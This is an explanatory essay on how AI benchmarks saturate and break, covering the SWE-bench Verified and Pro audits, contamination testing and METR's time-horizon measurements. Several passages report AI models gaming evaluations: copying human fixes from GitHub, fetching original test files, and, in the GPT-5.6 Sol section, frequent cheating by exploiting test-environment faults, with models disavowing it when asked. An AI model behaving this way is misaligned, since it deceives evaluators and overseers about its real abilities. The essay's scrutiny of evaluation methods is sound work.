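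They list seven reasons for retiring a benchmark, of which saturation and contamination are the familiar ones. A test's answers may also be so unbalanced that a model can do well by always choosing the most common one, or its answer key may contain too many errors. A review of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined, though in only 6.49% of questions across the whole benchmark. The other three reasons concern changes outside the test: the task no longer matters, an assumption behind it no longer holds, or the words and labels have changed their meaning.

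Some faulty benchmarks need only partial retirement. MMLU's makers, for example, could remove or correct the virology questions and keep the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues call this partial deprecation. Whether a benchmark is retired in full or in part, they want someone to assess it regularly and publish a report that gives the reasons for the decision, a replacement if one exists, and guidance on how to read old scores. That person should then announce the decision wherever the benchmark first appeared. Version numbers would show which form of a test produced which score. San Joaquin and colleagues also recommend that makers plan for retirement when they create a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues agree, and suggest that makers decide in advance what they will do once the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models.

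The proposal gives no numerical thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues say their criteria would develop through precedent, like case law, and they want government bodies or industry groups to be able to retire a benchmark if its makers won't. This flexibility is reasonable, because a test that no longer separates the best models may still be useful for small ones. But it also lets a developer argue that a test that flatters its models is still useful. A threshold set before anyone knows which models will benefit would be harder to dispute.

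### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

People who write harder or fresher questions more or less take the design of the test for granted. Bowman and Dahl thought the design was the problem, and set out four conditions that a good benchmark of language understanding should meet. They believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four.

Bowman and Dahl's main condition is validity, which means that a good score should show that the model can do the task reliably within the kind of text the test covers. The questions must therefore include the full variety of language in that kind of text, and models must not be able to approach human scores through shortcuts. They knew of no simple check for this. Questions taken from real life often test factual knowledge more than understanding. Experts tend to write about the phenomena they already study, and paid non-experts to produce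 many easy, repetitive examples.

The answers must also be correct and unambiguous. Honest disagreement about an answer is harder to deal with than careless labeling, which can be caught by having several people check each label. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some pedants and regulators have said yes. In Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, 36% of the short answers that annotators gave differed significantly from the majority's. Majumdar found that the top scores on this benchmark had bunched together well below 100%, and such disagreement may be one reason. Disagreement can also produce misleading reports of superhuman performance, because a model can learn to predict the most popular answer while each human gives their own.

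Their condition about statistical power explains why it is so expensive to make a saturated test useful again. An improvement from 80% to 81% removes a twentieth of a model's errors, and so does one from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand questions can detect the first improvement, but Bowman and Dahl say the second needs about a hundred times as many. The standard-error formula gives a smaller multiple, about twelve, because scores near 98% also vary less from one sample to another. Bowman and Dahl estimated that, for a simple task, 500,000 questions with ten annotators each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

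Finally, a benchmark should not reward harmful social bias. A model can sometimes score better by assuming, for example, that a doctor is a man. Since nobody can write a complete list of harmful biases, Bowman and Dahl suggest attaching separate bias tests to the main one. SuperGLUE included a gender bias test that researchers were required to run, but most papers left out the result.

Bowman and Dahl argue against adversarial test sets, built from a current model's mistakes, as a solution to saturation. These guarantee room for improvement, but a new model can do well merely by making different mistakes. Suppose two models each fail a tenth of all questions, but rarely the same ones. On a test made from the first model's failures, the second will look far better, although the two are equally good. Researchers would have a reason to build unusual models, whether or not they are better. Such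 a test also omits whatever the first model has mastered, so a later model could lose those abilities without scoring lower.

Akhtar and colleagues are more favourable to adversarial collection, and list it among the ways to keep a benchmark useful for longer. The disagreement is partly about aims. Adversarial questions will keep scores from bunching at the top, but they can mislead about how well a model does a task, even when the benchmark is new.

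### Reading the transcripts of solved tasks

All of these remedies require somebody to write, check or withdraw questions. A recent alternative is to get more information from the existing ones. A benchmark usually scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, but there is also a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. Two models may both fix a bug, one directly and the other after a long series of bad guesses. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tested whether such differences could predict how models would do on harder tasks.

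The researchers recreated saturation using past models. They divided releases into half-year periods and, for each new group of models, used the previous period's models as references of known ability. A task counted as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it. The prediction methods were given only transcripts of successful attempts at saturated tasks, so the pass marks provided no information. The researchers then compared the predictions with the new models' measured ability on the remaining, harder tasks. The main results cover 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity.

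The best method was pairwise judging. A language model compared two correct transcripts for the same task and picked the one that seemed to come from the more capable model. It judged each pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever came first. The researchers used pairs of reference models to measure how often the judge picked the better model at a given difference in ability, which let them estimate a new model's ability from its win rate. For example, if the judge picks the better model 73% of the time when two models are one unit apart, a new model that wins 73% of its comparisons with a reference model is estimated to be one unit above it. The method combines many such estimates and gives more weight to the benchmarks on which the judge was more consistent.

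Pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Three other methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01. One had a judge rate each transcript alone, and the other two used simple features such as length or a numerical summary of the text. Since length and style predicted so little, the pairwise judge was probably responding to more than the length of the answers.

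But the baseline was easy to beat. It used no information from the scores and assumed that every new model was exactly as good as the average model of the previous half-year, although new models are usually better. A forecast that continued the recent trend might have been much closer, but the study doesn't include one. The typical error is also fairly large for comparing rival models. It is about half a unit (the square root of 0.26), and the eight models from early 2026 spanned only about one unit in coding. The method did best in coding, with an error of 0.14. Its improvement over the baseline was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics.

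The advantage of pairwise judging also shrank when the researchers used more fully saturated tasks. In the main experiment, weaker models could still fail some of the "saturated" tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that every model had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half, and in science it was slightly higher than the baseline's. A benchmark on which all the leading models score close to 100% is more like this stricter version, so the figure of 5.3 is probably optimistic for the benchmarks where people would most want to use the method.

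The judges' worst failure came in early 2025, when abilities were rising fastest and the first reasoning models in the study appeared. The judges had learned what a capable model's work looked like from models that did not reason at length, and they understated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others released in the same period. Hiding the reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error.

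One of the study's examples suggests why the judges can go wrong. Two models correctly answered a question about quantum physics. The weaker one gave the result as a standard fact, and the stronger one derived it. The judge correctly preferred the derivation, whichever answer came first, but missed an error in it. The model had stated that the squares of two quantities add up to 1, when they add up to 2. The judge seems to have rewarded the presence of a proof without checking it. A developer could train a model to write more impressive proofs without making it better at physics. In at least one case, giving the judge more transcripts made its predictions worse, as one would expect if its errors come from a consistent bias.

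Transcript judging costs only $55 to $105 for each half-year's comparisons, excluding the cost of running the models. It also worked on six closed models whose reasoning the judge couldn't see, though the researchers tried this only in coding. But it still needs harder tests to establish the abilities of the reference models, and those references go out of date quickly. For science models from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from the half-year before that, and 10.39 with references from 2023. At 0.47, the method was already slightly worse than assuming the new models were as good as the average model of late 2025. The transcripts of a saturated benchmark might therefore help evaluators for several months while they build a harder one.

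## Two coding benchmarks adopted and then withdrawn

When a benchmark is no longer useful, its replacement may not work either. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of whether models can fix software, and advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro. In July it retracted that advice after finding that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken.

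### How a bug report becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store and discuss code. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer with a solution submits a "pull request", which often contains new code and new tests. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned these records into a benchmark. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's tests. They ran the tests with and without the new code and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

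The model writes its patch from the issue and the project's code from before the human fix, without seeing the tests. The patch has to pass all the tests that failed before the fix, which show whether it solves the problem, and all those that passed both before and after the fix, which show whether it breaks anything else. The average issue is 195 words long, the average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changes about 33 lines.

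The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because of weak elicitation, as a search program chose which files the model could read and often supplied none of the ones that needed changing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 later scored between 2.7% and 28.3% on an easier subset, depending on the scaffold.

The tests were also a problem, because programmers write them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to make them accept every correct solution. In one task from the software library scikit-learn, the issue described a setting called "copy" that had no effect. The hidden test required the program to warn users that the setting was obsolete, in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen in a discussion the model couldn't see. A patch that made the setting work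 would have failed.

### The human-checked version

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous abilities. A test that underestimates models is hazardous for that purpose. Working with the benchmark's creators, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI removed any task that at least one of them reported as having a serious problem. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI picked 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

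GPT-4o scored 33.2% on Verified, about twice its 16% on the original. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if many of the discarded tasks were impossible.

The developers rated each task on whether the issue was clear enough and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could mention other faults, such as tests that were easy to fool, only in a free comment, so the check was better at catching tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. OpenAI also warned at the time that contamination was likely.

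### What OpenAI found in 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast episode with two OpenAI staff members, mentions that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.1 points below its predecessor. The models might have stopped improving at this kind of work, or the tasks still unsolved might have been faulty.

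OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they accepted only one way of writing the solution. One task involved pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The model had to make a diagram-drawing feature use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The programmer who solved the issue wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. The name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function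 fails.

In another 26 problems, the tests checked for things the issue didn't ask for. For example, a pull request to the mathematics library sympy had fixed three separate faults in one function. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models correctly fix the described fault and then fail the tests for the other two. The last seven problems had various other flaws.

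If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a perfect programmer would score 418/500, or 83.6%. The top score of 80.9% was less than three points below that, which would explain why progress had slowed.

This ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 points, that the company considered almost impossible. If the top model's score included as many passes of this kind, it had solved only about 374 of the 418 sound tasks, or 89%, and still had room to improve.

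The audit also covered only tasks that a model often failed. This selection helps find tests that reject correct answers, but it is likely to miss tests that accept wrong ones, because models tend to pass lenient tests. The share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark could therefore be higher than 82 in 500. The research institute Epoch AI had earlier estimated the error rate at 5–10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that estimate but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

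### Testing for contamination

The 31 surprising passes made OpenAI suspect that models had seen the answers. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. It had apparently learned this from later public information about Django, so it could have had this advantage without seeing the benchmark.

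To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For every task in Verified, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much specific information the other model revealed. Where contamination looked strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

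All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a hint that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The model reproduced the human-written fix, including a check for a missing password, which the hint didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a fix when it received only the task's ID.

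This establishes that the models had seen some of the answers. But OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks were affected, and a model that can recite a fix when prompted won't necessarily use it when working on the bug. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but gives no figures. Its claim that higher scores "increasingly" reflected exposure to the benchmark is plausible, but the examples alone can't show how much of the improvement came from exposure.

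### Scores above the ceiling

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview later scored 93.9% on Verified, or about 470 of the 500 tasks. If OpenAI's audit is right, at least 51 of those passes were on flawed tasks.

Memorisation is an obvious explanation, and Anthropic tested for it. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of part of the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a new model), describes the method. Another Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised. Copied code and distinctive comments counted as evidence, but not similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then excluded every suspicious problem from the scores of all the models it was comparing. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, from the same set of summaries, the improvement over earlier models remained however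 strict the filter was. One earlier model, Opus 4.6, had scored 80.8%.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against the kind of help GPT-5.2 got from knowing about `edit_only`, because a model that remembers one name and writes the rest itself produces a patch that looks original. The newer model might also remember more of these details than the older one, in which case some of the improvement would still come from memory.

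A model that is better at programming could also pass some flawed tasks honestly. The name `get_annotation` is a reasonable choice, and a model that has learned a project's conventions may guess what its programmers would have written. Some of the engineers may also have been too quick to call a task unfair. A rise from 81% to 94% probably reflects a real improvement, but its size is uncertain because leaderboard scores can't separate these causes.

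### The recommended replacement

The data company Scale AI had released SWE-bench Pro in September 2025. Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, including some tasks that would take a professional hours or days. They kept part of the benchmark private and stated that people had verified all the tasks. Published scores mostly use the public part, which has 731 tasks in several programming languages. Each task lists the requirements and describes the interface, meaning the names and inputs of the functions that the tests will call. In principle, this information would have prevented the problem with `get_annotation`.

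OpenAI recommended Pro because it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there using its questioning method. It had not yet audited Pro's tests the way it had just audited Verified's. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) would also use the benchmark to track progress. CAIS measured 50.5% for GPT-5.4 with a plain scaffold and 54.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. CAIS also found that agents could look up the existing fixes, and tried to block this.

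A day after OpenAI's recommendation, an independent critic published an audit of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks and urged people not to switch. The critic, who used Claude for the analysis, thought Pro was much worse than Verified, mainly because its tests were too lenient. One task asked for a way to join a web forum with an invitation but no email address, yet both of its tests supplied an email address. In another task, a correct solution would fail because the benchmark kept tests from before the project fixed a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of".

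OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, four and a half months later. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, an automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and studying the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classed 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both would have missed any faults there.

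Many of the faults had also appeared in Verified, such as overly strict tests and prompts that omitted something the tests required. Some prompts were actively misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a task that asked for one space where the hidden test expected two.

OpenAI found far fewer lenient tests than the critic had. Its engineers chose leniency as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. The filter may have missed lenient tests, since a model that passes one raises little suspicion. The critic may also have counted tests that a panel of engineers would have considered good enough. Random sampling was the better way to estimate how common each fault was, but a sample of 100 tasks checked by one reviewer leaves a lot of room for error.

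### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

A model scored 80.3% on the benchmark, which is about 587 passes. If engineers were right that 34.1% of the tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so at least 105 of those passes were on broken tasks.

Lenient tests account for part of this, because they are broken in a way that makes passing easier. The engineers' 9.4% is about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of these and every sound task, it would have 551 passes, leaving about 36 to explain. Some of those could be lucky or well-informed guesses about what a test checked.

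Others could be copies. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model with internet access copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, it still solved 237 of them, or about two thirds. The other 114 are worth 15.6 percentage points on the 731 tasks, so copying inflated the score considerably, though a few of the 114 may have failed by chance on the second run. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for the model that scored 80.3%.

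So a score on Pro could be too high or too low, and the net error would differ between models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had removed Pro from its coding index in June because some models were copying solutions. The Decoder reports that the removal raised OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, from 65 to 76 points, putting it ahead of Anthropic's agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

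### Repairing Pro

In October 2026 Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version of Pro. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers spend 404 hours examining 200 tasks that AI agents and a human auditor had flagged. Where a prompt left something out, they added it. They then gave the new prompt to an engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution, and kept the change only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. They discarded tasks whose tests were wrong, because changing a test to suit the prompt would change what the benchmark measures.

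They repaired 391 of the 642 tasks in the new version and discarded 89 others. The repaired and discarded tasks make up 66% of the original benchmark. For 223 tasks, however, the only specific change was to the files that run the grading, so two thirds of Pro wasn't necessarily broken in OpenAI's sense. They counted 34 tasks, or 4.7% of the benchmark, whose main fault was insufficient testing. That is close to the figure from OpenAI's agents and suggests that the critic overestimated how often leniency was serious. Still, one of the discarded tasks would have passed a storage feature that never returned any stored data.

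Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired tasks, all but four of them. The team had corrected the prompts of 27 tasks, including 18 that no agent setup had solved in the team's earlier tests. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. Anyone who had cited the old failures as evidence that models couldn't do such work would have understated the models' abilities.

These scores may also slightly favor Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, because the team found some of the faults it repaired by examining those models' failures. Agents can no longer look up the fixes during the test, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that agents remember them from training. The repaired benchmark is saturated at the top, though it still separates cheaper models, whose scores go down to 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

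### The tests that took over

OpenAI didn't name a successor when it retracted its recommendation. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows how unsettled the field has been since. The index used a hard subset of Pro in May 2026, DeepSWE from June, FrontierCode from October and a new version of FrontierCode from November.

DeepSWE has 113 tasks. According to Epoch AI, its makers wrote them from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix for a model to have learned. They also wrote the tests by hand to check what the program does, not how it is written. These choices address the main faults of Verified and Pro.

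FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says that more than 20 experienced maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, worked on the tasks, at about 40 hours per task, and wrote the grading criteria. The criteria go beyond passing tests, which matters because code can pass and still be of little use to the project. A solution scores zero if it has a fault that would make a maintainer reject it. Cognition claims that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than Pro does.

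The index's other two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, have also needed corrections. Terminal-Bench sets tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-Atlas asks questions about a body of code. In November the index switched to a new version of Terminal-Bench, whose makers had corrected graders that rejected valid solutions. Artificial Analysis also reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria in SWE-Atlas to get more consistent verdicts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports unearned passes in an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and in a part of SWE-Atlas that asks agents to write tests. In one case, the agent had fetched the original test file from the internet and copied it.

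Artificial Analysis now has a language model read the record of every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench and gives zero to any that cheated. On FrontierCode, it uses an automatic scanner and sends doubtful cases to a model. A model also grades part of the work on FrontierCode and all the answers on SWE-Atlas. Model grading allows more realistic tasks than fixed tests do, but the model can make mistakes that are harder to spot than a missing function name.

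The tasks in the current FrontierCode are private, so no outsider can examine them the way the critic of Pro examined 100 tasks in an afternoon or two. If one of FrontierCode's criteria is wrong, Cognition's staff and the few others with access are the most likely to discover it.

### Developers as auditors

OpenAI helped to create Verified, reported its own models' scores on it, and then decided when it was no longer valid. It recommended Pro, then retracted the recommendation in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* points out. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on the subset of Pro in Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. A company in this position has a reason to examine its models' failures more closely than their successes, and to stop trusting a benchmark when a rival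 is ahead.

There is no evidence that this motive drove either decision, and some evidence against it. OpenAI's contamination report began with its own models. The critic and Artificial Analysis had both rejected Pro before OpenAI did, and Scale AI, which had an interest in defending its benchmark, afterwards repaired or discarded most of it. Developers are also well placed to audit benchmarks because they can run their models thousands of times and afford to pay engineers. Dan and colleagues found that some faults were discovered only when a strong model wrote a reasonable solution and the tests rejected it.

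The more serious criticism is that OpenAI recommended Pro before checking its tests, on the same day it explained how badly the tests in Verified had failed. A check needn't have taken much work. If 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken, a random sample of 100 will give an estimate between about 21% and 39% in 95% of cases, provided the reviewers judge each task correctly. Scale AI's engineers needed about two hours per flagged task, so reviewing the sample would take them roughly 200 hours. A random sample would include tasks that models pass as well as tasks they fail, so it could reveal tests that are too lenient as well as tests that are too strict. Someone without a model in the ranking could do the check and publish the result before anyone recommends the benchmark.

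## METR's time horizon at the limit of its tasks

A percentage score stops being informative once the best models pass nearly every sound task on a benchmark. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, reports results in hours. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the figure from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The scale has no obvious maximum, but METR can measure only as far as its tasks allow, and three months after that release it warned that they could not support readings above 16 hours.

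### From human hours to a curve

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, that is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check.

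The current task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, ranging in length from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR chooses a scaffold by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set and records passes and failures.

Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. METR gives a formula that simplifies to

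p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 to 20 minutes counts as much as going from 10 to 20 hours. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so nine tasks from one family count as much as three unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it redraws the families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refits the curve each time.

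The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's original figures for that model. Its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. For p to be 0.8 at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β has to equal 1/4, which gives

β = ln 4 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

With this slope, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task doubles in length. The curve predicts 71% success on one-hour tasks, 43% on eight-hour tasks and 28% on 24-hour tasks. If the 80% horizon had been half the 50% horizon, β would have been 2, and the curve would have predicted 4% success on 24-hour tasks. Two models with the same 50% horizon could therefore have very different success rates on day-long tasks.

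The same two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR, points out that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, and a flatter curve drops below 80% sooner.

### What a 12-hour horizon does not mean

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A 12-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can run unattended for 12 hours.

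A 12-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an employer can automate any job made up of 12-hour tasks. METR's tasks come with everything a newcomer needs, whereas an experienced employee relies on earlier conversations and knowledge of the code. METR therefore compares its tasks to work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

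The figure also applies mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR used the same method in other domains, time horizons were fairly similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen.

Even within software, a model can be much more reliable on some tasks than on others of the same length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which kind of task they had could get much better results than the average suggests.

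Some work is worth handing to a model only if the model almost never fails, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon. That would take around 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could reach a 99% success rate at any length.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs long tasks that the model fails as well as shorter ones that it passes. The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. Only 14 of the first 170 tasks were longer than that. In January 2026 METR raised the number to 31 out of 228, but it had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take.

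The additional tasks made the estimates more precise. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But the tasks also changed the estimates for models that had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR had also moved to new testing software, but it attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

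The improvement in precision did not last. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, so more than half of that range lies beyond any task the model attempted. The estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, the previous leader, released two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether progress had really sped up. David Rein of METR stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

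On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours and the warning about measurements above that level. This lower bound is still informative because it rests on tasks the model completed. But it doesn't establish which tasks are too long for the model, and a company would need to know that to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

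In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the alarm over this result was misplaced, because 50% is a low bar and the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He is right about 80%, where Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts Mythos's horizon at about four hours, since METR has many more tasks of that length. A 95% horizon would be much less useful. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 puts it at about two minutes, which mostly reflects how often the model fails trivial tasks. Someone who can check the result and try again may also care more about what a model can do half the time.

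### How much the calculation matters

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. The procedure had included regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme values, and this made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model's flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A METR researcher then tested other reasonable changes:

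| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leave out public tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Cap all task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models | Little change |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, possibly 0–60% | Perhaps 20% higher, possibly 0–50% |

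The choice of curve matters because models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so a few failures can flatten it a lot. With few long tasks to constrain the other end, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. The researcher showed this by altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. These results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

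The researcher also checked how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and it gave Opus 4.6 a time horizon of only a little over eight hours.

Models may have seen public tasks in training, a problem known as contamination. Excluding these tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from five tasks that METR took from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. Opus 4.5 had failed one of these on every attempt, while Opus 4.6 passed it every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. The researcher suspects that the model is good at this type of task. If so, contamination does not explain the difference, but a handful of tasks still changed the headline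 figure by nearly five hours.

The human times are noisy too. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, and the tasks with those times determine the strongest models' horizons.

Most of these changes would lower the 12-hour estimate, though not below the five-hour lower bound of its interval. Other choices would raise it. METR ignores people who try a task and fail, and its task lengths would increase if it counted a failed ten-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than ten hours. The researcher considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than anything in the calculation.

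In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people METR timed are a small and biased sample of its staff's peers. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The rate at which horizons grow would be unchanged, and METR considers that rate its most important result. But the rate would also be wrong if the errors were concentrated in long tasks, which only recent models can do. An economist at METR similarly warned that, because most long tasks have no measured human times, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. The rate also depends on which tasks are in the set. Horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones.

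### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem. The model cheated so often that its result depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. METR had reported this behaviour a year earlier, and noted that models would disavow it when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

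OpenAI provided the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one with fewer restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning, and it received a guide to setting up OpenAI's own scaffold and answers to a questionnaire about risk. With this access, METR (2026) obtained three estimates of the 50% horizon:

- 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours;
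- 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

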